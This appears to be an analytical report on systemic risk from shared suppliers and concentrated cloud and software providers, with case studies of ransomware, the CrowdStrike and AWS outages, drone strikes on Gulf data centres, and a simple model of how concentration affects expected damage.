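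An intruder could still switch off the cooling. Food would warm up much more slowly than with the heaters on, giving staff more time to respond. They would need a thermometer and alarm separate from the hacked controller, since the controller may report a normal temperature. The blood service had working alarms and saved its stock.

With these limits, a store that wants to turn a freezer into a chiller would have to pay for a technician's visit, which remote access was meant to avoid, and old equipment may need new parts. Lamplmair expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to make manufacturers responsible for such safeguards, but the Act mainly covers new products, and most of the controllers hacked in France were old ones.

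### The ransomware attack on Blue Yonder

The freezer attackers had to take over controllers in hundreds of stores, and a store with a good password could keep them out. In the Blue Yonder attack, a customer's own precautions protected it much less, because the hackers broke into the supplier.

Blue Yonder, an American company owned by Panasonic, sells software that retailers and manufacturers use to forecast demand, run warehouses and schedule staff. The software includes AI. On 21 November 2024, a week before Thanksgiving, the company was hit by ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for unlocking them. The attack disrupted the computers on which Blue Yonder hosted software for some of its customers. The company said it saw no suspicious activity in a separate service that it ran on Microsoft's public cloud, so the attack may have affected some customers and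 not others who used the same software.

Starbucks lost access to the system its North American cafés used to schedule staff and track their hours. The cafés stayed open while managers recorded hours by hand, and the company promised to pay employees for all the time they had worked.

The British supermarket chain Morrisons had a harder time because the attack stopped the system that managed its warehouses for fresh food. Morrisons switched to a backup process that kept food moving but left gaps in deliveries, and later said the incident had hurt its Christmas trading. Sainsbury's, a larger British chain that also used Blue Yonder, relied on contingency plans and said within days that its service was back.

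Blue Yonder restored service to its customers gradually, and some were still waiting in December. Early that month a ransomware group called Termite claimed responsibility and said it had stolen 680 gigabytes of data.

The three companies described problems with schedules and warehouses, not with AI forecasts. A store can probably cope more easily with a week without forecasts, since a manager can order roughly what it sold the week before. A warehouse with thousands of products is much harder to run without the system that records where everything is, especially when the products are fresh food that spoils quickly.

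### Co-op and Marks & Spencer in 2025

Two attacks on British retailers in 2025 show the damage from losing such systems more clearly, although the hackers targeted the retailers directly. The Business Times reports that the attack on the Co-op disrupted deliveries, left some stores short of fresh food and reduced sales by more than £200 million. The attack on Marks & Spencer disrupted online services for four months and cost an estimated £300 million in operating profit. Marks & Spencer told investors that manual work had increased its food waste and logistics costs. The attackers reportedly wanted money, and investigators focused on groups that trick staff into giving them access, as the Binance hackers did.

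Marks & Spencer alone therefore lost several times more than most estimates of the damage from the refrigeration attack across the whole of France. The figures are only roughly comparable, since one is lost profit and the others are mostly spoiled stock, but the length of the disruption probably explains much of the difference. The freezers in Normandy were cold again the same day, while Marks & Spencer needed months to restore its systems. A long outage in ordering or warehouse software can do a food retailer more harm than an attack on its freezers, though hackers who want publicity may prefer to burn freezers.

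## Does relying on one operator make failure costlier?

Blue Yonder's customers lost their software on the same day because they shared a supplier. If each had run its own software, they might well have had as many outages over the years, but on different days. Whether that would have been better depends on how quickly the damage grows as more services stop at once.

### Ten regions with one operator or ten

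Suppose a country has ten regions, and the system that runs the electricity supply in each has a 2% chance of failing in any year. If one region loses power, its neighbours can send electricity, repair crews and spare parts, but fewer neighbours can help as more regions fail. Suppose damage therefore grows with the square of the number of regions without power, so that losing one region causes 1 unit of damage, losing two causes 4 and losing all ten causes 100.

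In the first version, each region has its own operator and the failures are independent. In 82% of years no region fails, in about 17% one fails, and in 1.5% two fail. Three or more fail in fewer than one year in a thousand. The average damage is 0.236 units a year.

In the second version, one operator runs all ten regions, so a failure takes down the whole country. A failure happens in 2% of years and causes a loss of 100 units, so the average loss is 2 units a year, about 8.5 times as much as in the first version.

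In both versions, an average of 0.2 regions fail each year. The gap comes entirely from assuming that damage grows faster than the number of regions down, and the results are very different under other assumptions.

| How damage grows | Ten independent operators | One shared operator | Shared operator breaks even if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for one region or ten | 0.18 | 0.02 | 9 times more often |
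| In proportion to the number down | 0.20 | 0.20 | equally often |
| To the power 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.5 times less often |
| To the power 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 3 times less often |
| With the square | 0.24 | 2.00 | 8.5 times less often |
| With the cube | 0.31 | 20.00 | 64 times less often |

If damage grows with the square of the number of parts that fail at once, a shared operator has to fail only about once in 424 years to do no more harm on average than ten separate operators that each fail once in 50 years. The first row describes a service that needs every part to work, such as a payment that passes through ten companies' computers. Ten separate operators are much worse for that service, because each of them can stop it.

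Hardly anyone has measured which row is realistic. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites figures from the companies RiskRecon and Cyentia on the cost of security breaches. The median breach cost $77,200 when it affected a single organisation and $999,500, or 13 times as much, when it spread to several. About eight other organisations suffered for each one where a breach began, and 13 times the cost for roughly nine times as many victims corresponds to a power of about 1.2. Among the costliest 5% of breaches, the ratio was 26, which corresponds to a power of about 1.5.

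These figures are only a hint, because they concern stolen data and disrupted companies, and the organisations in the larger incidents may simply have been bigger. If they did apply to infrastructure, a shared operator would need to be one and a half to three times as reliable as the separate ones, which a good company could plausibly manage. For a power grid, the harm probably grows closer to the square of the blackout's size, at least once the blackout is so wide that no neighbouring grid is still working to help restart it.

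ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, reached a similar conclusion about banks and investment firms that move their computing to the cloud. Its *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks* (2021) applies a simplified model to data on past operational failures. The analysis suggests that cloud providers must be "significantly more resilient than firms" to make the financial system safer, because one provider's outage stops many firms at the same time.

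Insurers have reason to worry about concentration even if total damage rises only in proportion to the number of regions hit. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, model an insurer whose customers depend on several cloud providers. In an ordinary year, a few customers have unrelated outages, and premiums from all customers cover the claims. In a stressed year, one provider fails and all its customers claim at once. In the ten-region example, an insurer able to pay for two regions a year would run out of money about once in 1,150 years if the regions had separate operators, and about once in 50 years if they shared one.

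Their model also shows how customers can limit the harm themselves. For example, a customer might lose a fixed amount for each day of a four-day outage, with its losses then shrinking steadily to zero over the next two days. Its total loss is five days' worth. If it can switch to a backup plan after one day, and the plan halves its losses from then on, the total falls to three. Lopez and Nkameni advise insurers to balance their customers across providers, much as flood insurers avoid covering too many houses in one valley.

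### How many operators are enough

There are usually options between one operator and ten. If *m* operators of equal size share the regions, the expected damage in the squared model is 0.04 + 1.96/*m*. Most of the benefit comes from the first few operators. Two operators reduce the expected damage from 2 to 1.02, and five reduce it to 0.43.

Adding operators gives much less protection when their shares are unequal. If one operator runs seven regions and three others run one each, the expected damage is 1.06, slightly worse than with two equal operators. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition economists use to measure concentration, gives the same ranking. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. According to Geer, Jardine and Leverett, economists regard a market above 2,500 as very concentrated. The market with four unequal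 operators scores 5,200.

These calculations assume that the operators fail independently, but operators that share technology can fail together. Suppose all ten separate operators use the same controller, and a flaw in it takes down every region in 0.5% of years. The expected damage rises from 0.236 to about 0.73. Although the flaw causes an outage only once in 200 years on average, it accounts for two-thirds of the expected damage.

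| Number of equal operators | No shared flaw | Shared flaw in 0.5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

Separate ownership still helps, but much less than it appeared to. Adding operators that use the same equipment cannot bring the damage below 0.5. If the flaw struck in about 1.8% of years, ten separate operators would be no better than a single operator without the flaw. The Polish wind and solar farms had many owners but shared default passwords, so they were closer to the right-hand column than a list of their owners would have suggested.

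### The warning about a software monopoly

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), the best-known early warning about this kind of uniformity, argued that Microsoft's dominance in office computers was a danger to society. Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems and similar software sold in the United States in 2002, so one attack could work on almost every computer.

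Like NIST, they thought that redundancy, meaning a duplicate system, protects against random faults but not against an attack that works on both copies. Only diversification, meaning different kinds of equipment, protects against such an attack. In the ten-region model, redundancy reduces the 2% and diversification reduces the 0.5%.

They also thought breaking Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company would accomplish little, because it would create two monopolies. They wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details rivals needed to make compatible products. They also wanted a rule that no operating system could run more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government, which they said "would moot monoculture risk".

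The model does not support such a strong claim. A 50% limit would allow two suppliers to hold half the market each, and the expected damage would be 1.02. This is about half the damage under a monopoly but over four times the damage with ten independent operators.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade association that published the report, had long campaigned against Microsoft in competition cases, but said that Geer and his co-authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report appeared, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). When Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would build some variation into Windows itself, he felt "total vindication".

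The critics mostly accepted that relying on one system is dangerous but doubted that diversifying would solve the problem. The networking specialist Bradner (2004) agreed that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but he thought it nearly impossible to find more than three. Infrastructure has the same shortage of alternatives, since a handful of companies supply most refrigeration controllers.

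Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later found three weaknesses in their argument. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, pointed out that computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and updates. Storm, an especially virulent Windows worm, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. In the model, if the shared flaw takes down five regions instead of ten, the expected damage falls from 0.73 to about 0.37.

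Schneier's second objection was cost. A company with two operating systems needs experts in both, and one system secured by specialists may be safer than two maintained by generalists. His third was that two systems are little better than one, and may be worse, because an intruder can choose the weaker. This differs from the model, in which a second operator halves the damage, because Schneier was thinking of a single company's network. An intruder who gets in anywhere on such a network can do harm everywhere, as in the first row of the first table, whereas a country with two separate grids can lose one and keep the other.

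### Shared algorithms

The argument about monopoly concerned rare disasters, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong.

Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or buy a more accurate ranking that one vendor sells to both. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires its favourite of the applicants who are left. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which both firms do best to buy the vendor's ranking, yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own.

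A firm that picks more accurately leaves a poorer choice for the other, and neither firm considers that harm when it decides to buy the vendor's ranking. Independent rankings also give the second firm a fresh opinion, while a shared ranking gives it only the vendor's second choice.

Something similar could happen on a power grid, though nobody seems to have shown it. If neighbouring operators all used one company's forecast, they might all plan to buy the same spare generation on the same cold evening. They would then be short of power even though each had the best forecast available.

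Later studies of hiring have been less alarming. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of welfare in one such market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. Raghavan now takes a milder view too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find shared algorithms "less problematic than [their] critics have supposed". They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whichever software the firms use, in answer to the common objection that an applicant rejected by one firm's software will be rejected everywhere.

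This answer does not carry over to infrastructure. A job that one applicant misses goes to another, but nobody gains the electricity a region loses in an outage. The number of outages is also not fixed, unlike the number of jobs. Their more useful suggestion is to package several algorithms into one that everyone uses. This can do at least as well as separate algorithms, and often better, but they are unsure whether it is practical. If control rooms used such a package, its failure would also affect all of them.

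Combining AI models helps only if they make different mistakes, and two experiments from 2026 suggest that they often make the same ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a test in which ten AI agents running on the same language model answered yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so the ten agents provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

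If the ten regions' failures were as strongly correlated as those errors, the expected damage would be about 1.4, much closer to the figure for one shared operator than for ten independent ones. This only illustrates how little ten separate operators might gain if they all relied on copies of the same AI, because the correlation comes from forecasting questions rather than power cuts.

Buying from rival AI companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and finds that the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The study suggests that the companies train their models on much of the same public text, with similar methods. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one good forecaster will usually surprise another. The OpenAI model tested, GPT-4o, is also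 now old. A second AI supplier would still be valuable if the first went offline, but it would be a poor check on the first one's judgement.

### What large suppliers do better

One argument for concentration is that large suppliers can put more money and expertise into security. The Financial Stability Board's *Third-party dependencies in cloud services* (2019) notes that cloud providers invest heavily in security and spread their equipment over many places, which may make individual institutions considerably more resilient. Some protection also improves with size alone. Geer, Jardine and Leverett give the example of antivirus companies, which detect new malicious software sooner when their products run on more customers' computers.

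Small operators are often the weakest. A town waterworks has no security staff, so almost any competent supplier would protect it better than it can protect itself. If the separate operators fail in 5% of years and the shared one in 1%, the shared operator fails a fifth as often. That is not enough to offset its larger failures if damage grows with the square of a failure's size, but it is more than enough if damage grows with its size to the power 1.5.

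Opinions differ on how large the cloud providers' advantage is. Rai and Tasman, in *Banking on a single cloud platform?*, accept that the major cloud companies offer better security than any single bank could achieve, but still consider concentration the main risk. The BIS, an institution owned by central banks, judges only that large providers can offer computing about as robust as financial firms could build for themselves. If a provider is no more robust than its customers would be on their own, relying on it would increase the expected damage whenever damage grows faster than the number of customers affected.

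Large companies can also be slower to repair security flaws. Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite a study of 300 companies. Those with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 157 days longer than those with up to 500 to repair three-quarters of the flaws that attackers were not yet exploiting. A large company has more systems to check and more people who must approve a change. These were ordinary companies, though, and cloud providers may be quicker because updating computers is their business.

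Uniform software can be a defence against some kinds of attack. In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put virtually identical software on all its desktop computers, and it asked a group of experts about the risk. Schneider (2008) reports their advice in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. An attacker may exploit bad settings, a flaw in the software, or one computer's trust in another. Standard software helps prevent bad settings, because experts can get one set right and apply it everywhere. It makes software flaws more dangerous, because every machine has the same ones. The experts recommended going ahead with an added precaution.

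Automated diversity is a precaution in which the computer rearranges a program's layout in memory every time it starts. People use the program as before, but an attack that expects to find something in a particular place usually fails. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) defended combining uniform software with automated diversity as a sensible policy. The combination gives a company the low cost of uniform software and some of the safety of variety.

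This defence suits infrastructure less well than offices because a failed attack generally crashes the program, turning a break-in into an outage. An office worker whose computer crashes loses a few minutes but keeps the company's secrets, whereas if the program runs a pump, the crash may be what the attacker wanted.

The attacks in Poland, France and Minnesota mostly exploited bad settings, such as default passwords and controllers open to the internet. By the Air Force experts' reasoning, one competent operator with standard settings would have been best placed to prevent them. This is the strongest evidence in recent events for relying on fewer operators. But the same experts warned that once an organisation has fixed its settings, attackers will turn to flaws in the software, where uniformity is a weakness.

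Bank of America and Morgan Stanley each chose one main cloud provider in 2021 because spreading work across several had proved too complex and expensive, according to Ascierto (2022) in *Concerns over cloud concentration risk grow*. The providers' tools differ, so a bank needs separate specialists for each. JPMorgan decided differently because its managers worried about having too little control over a single provider, and about how long it would take to move elsewhere during a major outage and then move back.

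They disagree partly about what a second provider is for. A company that runs half its services on each of two clouds will have more outages, but each will do less damage. To keep everything running, it must be able to run each service on either cloud, which means paying twice for much of the work. Banks can afford this but most water utilities cannot, so a manual fallback may be a cheaper backup for them than a second provider.

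### What cheap automated attacks change

Large suppliers attract more attacks because attackers prefer products that many people use. An infection also spreads faster when the next computer is likely to have the same software. A Freedom to Tinker blog post (2004) called this extra risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty".

Geer, Jardine and Leverett compare a hypothetical small organisation that stops 75% of attacks with a large provider that stops 99.9%. If each faces one attack, the small organisation would be safer with the provider. But the provider's chance of stopping every attack falls as attacks accumulate, reaching 75% after 287 attacks. If the provider faces more than 287 attacks for each one on the small organisation, the small organisation is safer on its own.

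AI tools such as ARTEX make attacks cheaper, and their effect depends on where the additional attacks go. If Roth is right that more of them will now reach obscure targets, a small organisation that once faced one attack for every 500 on the provider might face one for every 50. It would then do better to move to the provider, so in this respect cheaper attacks strengthen the case for large suppliers.

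The ten-region model supports the same conclusion. Suppose attacks cause all the failures, and every operator, separate or shared, faces ten times as many as before. A separate operator's chance of failing in a year rises from 2% to about 18%. Several regions are then often down at once by coincidence, and the expected damage with ten operators rises from 0.236 to 4.8. A shared operator that previously caused the same expected damage as the ten separate ones would now cause about 2.3, or about half as much. Keeping operators separate therefore gives less protection when failures are common.

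AI that makes attacks easier also weakens the case for large suppliers in one way. A successful attack on the shared operator still takes down everything that depends on it, and a well-funded attacker may use the same AI to search more thoroughly for weaknesses in the one target worth the effort. The main threat to the country may then be a single, patiently prepared attack on the supplier, which the number of attacks does not measure.

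Diverse equipment may also lose some of its value. Ten brands of controller protect a country partly because an attacker has to learn ten systems, and AI made that learning much quicker in the attacks on Siemens controllers. If an attacker can write a script for each additional brand in an afternoon, ten brands will slow an attack but no longer stop it. The attacker would still need to find a different flaw in each brand, but AI is speeding up that search too.

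### Lock-in and who bears the losses

Customers often cannot replace a failing supplier with a more reliable one. Geer and his co-authors argued in 2003 that Microsoft had deliberately made its programs hard to separate from Windows, and that anyone who wanted to exchange documents with Office users needed Office too. *Compute Concentration and Systemic Risk in the Digital Economy* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes cloud customers in a similar position because migrations are complicated and providers' services work poorly with those of other companies. Rai and Tasman think that most banks greatly overestimate how fast they could move to another provider in a crisis.

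A supplier whose customers cannot leave has less reason to pay for spare capacity. Suppose that an outage in one region costs €10 million and that damage grows with the square of the number of regions that fail. A failure in all ten regions then costs €1 billion, and a 2% chance of it each year is an expected loss of €20 million a year. If the supplier's contracts make it pay each region €10 million for that region's own loss, but nothing for the added harm of all ten failing together, its expected bill is €2 million a year. A backup system that halved the risk would save the country €10 million a year and the supplier €1 million. If the backup cost €3 million a year, the supplier would not buy it.

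The regions face a similar problem when they choose a supplier. If the shared operator fails in 1.5% of years and each separate one in 2%, a region cuts its own outages by a quarter by joining, so each has a good reason to join. Once all ten have joined, the expected damage to the country is 1.5 instead of 0.236, more than six times as high. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the same pattern among financial firms that rely on the same few AI models, where concentration "converts individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability". No region has made a mistake, so advising each to choose more carefully would not help.

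Competition does not automatically improve security either. *Efficient Cyber Risk* (Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, 2020) models a client who sends transactions through financial platforms while a hacker tries to steal them. If the theft succeeds, the client loses the money and the platform loses only its fee. Two competing platforms charge lower fees and spend less on security than a single platform. In a large market, a single platform is harder to hack, but it charges so much for the extra security that clients are worse off.

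They conclude that regulators should be wary of companies that want to merge to improve security. Two platforms required to spend a minimum amount on security could be about as safe as the monopoly and cheaper for clients. Their model assumes that the harm to a client grows with the square of the amount stolen, which favors spreading risk, as the assumptions of the ten-region model do. It also concerns theft, and a client with money on two platforms loses only part of it if one is robbed. Someone with one electricity supply cannot spread the risk in that way.

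Brolley and his co-authors also warn that when competitors share a security system to save money, a hacker who breaks it reaches everyone's assets, as if the companies had merged. This is true even if the shared system is better than their own.

*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a Mercatus Center paper, argues that losses borne by others are not enough to prove that the market has failed, that market failures are much smaller than they first appear, and that naive regulation could do more harm than good. A supplier may already have good reasons to prevent a failure, for instance because a national blackout would ruin its reputation. In the example above, a reputation worth €200 million would be enough to justify the €3 million backup, since halving the risk would save the supplier €3 million a year.

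Whether suppliers' incentives fall far short therefore depends on quantities that mostly haven't been measured. Lawfare quotes Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complaining that there was little research on the gap between the cyber risk a business has reason to reduce and the risk society would want it to reduce. Regulators could start to measure the gap if suppliers had to report how many customers each outage affected, how long it lasted and what it cost them. Regulators could also use these reports to check whether damage grows with the square of the number of customers affected or with a power closer to 1.2.

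## Cloud and software failures that hit many services at once

Suppliers rarely publish what an outage cost their customers, but after a large one they often explain how it happened. Suppliers have published such accounts of three failures, caused by a faulty security update in 2024, a timing error in a cloud company's software in 2025, and drone strikes on data centres in 2026. Each time, some of the supplier's customers kept working while others stopped. A backup was often not enough, because many backups shared the weakness that had stopped the main system.

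### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of a break-in. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. It receives frequent small updates that tell it which new attack methods to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one of these updates at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024 as part of its regular operations.

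The update required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from a part of memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. The Hacker News (2024) calls this mismatch the most prominent of several shortcomings that together caused the failure. CrowdStrike's checking program was also designed for 21, so it passed the update.

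More than 8 million Windows computers began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The outage took television stations off the air, disrupted airlines and led hospitals to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed too early to download the correction. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete a file, often by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8 million computers would take 2 million hours. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

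A company that kept duplicate Windows servers for safety probably lost both, because both installed the same faulty update. Linux and macOS computers did not use the faulty file and kept working. This supported the case for diversification that Geer and his co-authors made in 2003.

Some customers used CrowdStrike's option to run an older version of Falcon, so that others would find any problems in the new one first. This did not protect them, because the option did not cover small updates like the faulty one, which went to everybody at once. After the failure, CrowdStrike promised to release small updates in stages too, and to give customers more control over when they arrived. Releasing the faulty update to 1% of computers first would have exposed the problem within minutes, with a small fraction of the damage.

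### Amazon's Virginia region in October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB failed in Northern Virginia, the most popular region of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). DynamoDB is a database service that customers use directly and that many of Amazon's other services also need. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the failure in unusual detail.

To connect to DynamoDB, a computer first looks up its address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. The addresses change constantly as AWS adds and repairs equipment, so software keeps the directory up to date. One program writes plans, each listing the current addresses. Three copies of another program put the plans into effect, each running in a different availability zone so that the others can continue if one zone fails.

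That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. While it worked, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its own, and the clean-up deleted the slow copy's plan because it was so far out of date. That left DynamoDB's directory entry empty, and the software could not repair it. Engineers restored it by hand at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

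The error could happen only because AWS ran more than one copy of the program to protect against losing a zone. Power and hardware kept working, but customers across the region lost access to DynamoDB, including those with servers in all three zones.

Most of the disruption came after the original fault was over. AWS rents out servers, and the software that manages them uses DynamoDB to check in with each physical machine every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, these connections gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work, restarted parts of the software and had all the connections back by 5:28 a.m.

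New servers could now start, but another backlog delayed their network settings. Load balancers, which divide traffic among servers and stop sending it to any that fail a health check, tested the new servers before their settings arrived. They removed these servers as faulty, then brought them back when the next test succeeded. The constant changes overloaded the testing system, which then began taking healthy capacity out of service. Generators had worsened the Spanish and Portuguese blackout in a similar way, by disconnecting from the grid. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched off the automatic removal, and connection errors fell.

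By 2:20 p.m. most services had recovered, about 14 and a half hours after the start. Some customers' data-analysis systems took until 4:05 a.m. the next day to recover. The empty directory entry lasted for less than a fifth of the main disruption, and cascading failures caused the rest.

CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder* reports that the AWS outage affected Starbucks, cryptocurrency exchanges and the messaging app Signal. The Week's *Blackouts* also lists schools, airports and hospitals, and heise online's *AWS Outage* mentions owners of internet-connected mattresses. Some people who phoned companies with call centres on AWS heard busy tones or silence. For almost three hours, AWS customers could not open support cases. The support centre had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty system that held account details sent it incorrect data,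 which locked out legitimate users.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. Many companies save money by running few servers overnight and starting more as customers wake up, but on the morning of 20 October they could not start more. A company that had paid to keep its daytime capacity running all night was much better off, provided its service did not need DynamoDB. Spare servers also helped prevent load balancer errors, which rose only where the remaining healthy capacity was too small for the traffic.

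Customers who needed DynamoDB could keep operating if they had paid AWS to maintain copies of their data in other regions. They could read and write those copies, although changes took a long time to travel between those regions and Virginia. AWS charges for storage and for every change in each region, so this protection can roughly double the database bill.

Even a second region was not completely separate. For an hour and a half, customers of one data-analysis service could not use some kinds of login in any region, because the service checked those logins in Virginia. AWS described this as a defect, and customers would have had trouble discovering it beforehand. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage revived a debate among engineers about whether to spread services over several regions or leave the public cloud.

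Two other large suppliers failed within a month. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had an outage just over a week later, after a mistaken settings change. In November a file at Cloudflare, which protects and routes traffic for many websites, unexpectedly doubled in size and spread across its network, knocking out services as unrelated as ChatGPT and the New Jersey transit authority's app.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 60% of the cloud market. After the Virginia failure, advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to review whether the market's structure was making other industries fragile. With more providers, fewer companies would have lost service on 20 October. But each company also chose whether to pay for a backup outside Virginia, and a less concentrated market would not by itself have made that backup cheaper.

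### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On the afternoon of 1 March 2026, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli attacks, objects struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. AWS (2026) reported in its running log that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. For the next 17 hours the standard backup plan mostly worked, though companies moving into the two remaining zones waited longer than usual for servers.

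On Monday morning a second of the three zones lost power. At almost the same time, AWS began investigating problems in its Bahrain region, where a drone had landed close to a data centre. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates. The strikes caused structural damage, and water used to fight the fires ruined some equipment.

Losing two zones was much worse than losing one. AWS designs its main storage service to survive the total loss of one zone, and on Sunday it did. DynamoDB keeps a copy of each item in three zones and accepts a change once two copies have confirmed it. This rule prevents the two sides of a split network from accepting conflicting changes, but a single surviving zone cannot satisfy it. With two zones down, many attempts to store or fetch data failed, and so did the many services that relied on the storage.

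The third zone still had power, and servers there kept running. But AWS could not start new servers anywhere in the region, and the web page and tools customers use to control their systems stopped working properly, so a customer with a healthy server in that zone might have been unable to move work onto it.

The plan assumed that the zones would fail independently. Zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other (Fortune, 2026). That is usually far enough apart to keep one fire or power cut from reaching them all, but it gives little protection in a country under air attack. In the ten-region model's terms, the war was a shared flaw that could take down every zone, however well AWS had built each one.

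The failure stopped many everyday digital services in the Gulf. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports serious outages at three big banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), at payment companies, and at Careem, a taxi and food delivery app. Talabat, another delivery app, and the trading app Sarwa had trouble too. The log also lists Bedrock, through which AWS customers use AI models, as disrupted in both countries, so a business that ran its AI there lost access to it as well as to its database.

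Several of these apps were back within days. EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, restored its website by moving to another AWS region and filling in the missing data by hand from copies on its office computers. Such copies cost little, and these worked because they were stored outside the cloud.

Banks, hospitals and government agencies often had no such option, because laws meant to protect citizens' data required them to keep their data inside the country. Christian says they had to either accept the outage or risk heavy fines, and thinks governments may eventually have to allow backups abroad. Encrypted backups in a friendly country, with the keys kept at home, might be a reasonable compromise, but the government would have to agree to this before a war.

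### What Iran said, and how long recovery took

Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had struck the Bahrain facility deliberately, to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions. It is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing. The publicly known harm fell mainly on ordinary businesses and their customers. The strikes were thought to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a war, and experts told Kahn that others would follow. Data centres are large, visible targets, and an attacker can disable one by destroying the cooling units outside.

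AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the recovery time. On 1 March it expected to need several hours, and on 2 March at least a day. It restored some functions by changing software, and by 3 March customers could again retrieve newly stored files. Many older files remained unavailable because they depended on damaged buildings. On 30 April AWS said that recovery would take several months.

The attacks on Bahrain continued. *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (w.media, 2026) reported a second disruption there on 24 March. *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (News On AIR, 2026) reports that Iran struck an AWS facility there on 1 April, a day after its Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies. The Guards again said they were aiming at data centres that supported enemy military and intelligence operations. During April a second zone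 failed, and the whole region went offline. On 21 July, when there was little service left to interrupt, the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) found no independent confirmation.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in the first Emirati zone to lose power. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones, including the one that had survived the first strikes, and promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. Nine months after the first strike, neither region had returned to normal.

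Most AWS customers in Bahrain had already left when the second zone failed, about a month after the first failed in March. AWS had been urging them to move since the first failure. Those who had not moved their data by April, and had no copy elsewhere, lost it. In the Emirates, the second zone failed 17 hours after the first, which was too little time for a large organisation to move anything it had not already copied.

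### The price of spare capacity

Suppose a service needs six servers to handle its busiest hour. Putting all six in one zone is cheapest, but the service stops if that zone fails. Applying the N-1 rule to buildings, as grid operators do to power lines, means putting three servers in each of three zones. The nine servers cost 50% more, but the service keeps running if any one zone fails.

To survive the loss of two zones, the customer needs six servers in each of the three, or 18 in total. Even then, it would have had trouble in the Emirates if it also relied on the region's shared storage. The customer could instead put nine of these servers in each of two regions, and would still have enough after losing one entire region and a zone in the other. For a company paying for more than the standard plan, a second region is usually a better buy than more zones in the first, although copying data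 between regions adds to the cost and the distance slows the service.

If a service can stop for some hours, the customer can spend less by keeping nine servers in its home region and only a copy of its data in another, where it rents servers when it needs them. It should rehearse the switch, because it may have to compete for those servers with every other customer that has just lost the same region.

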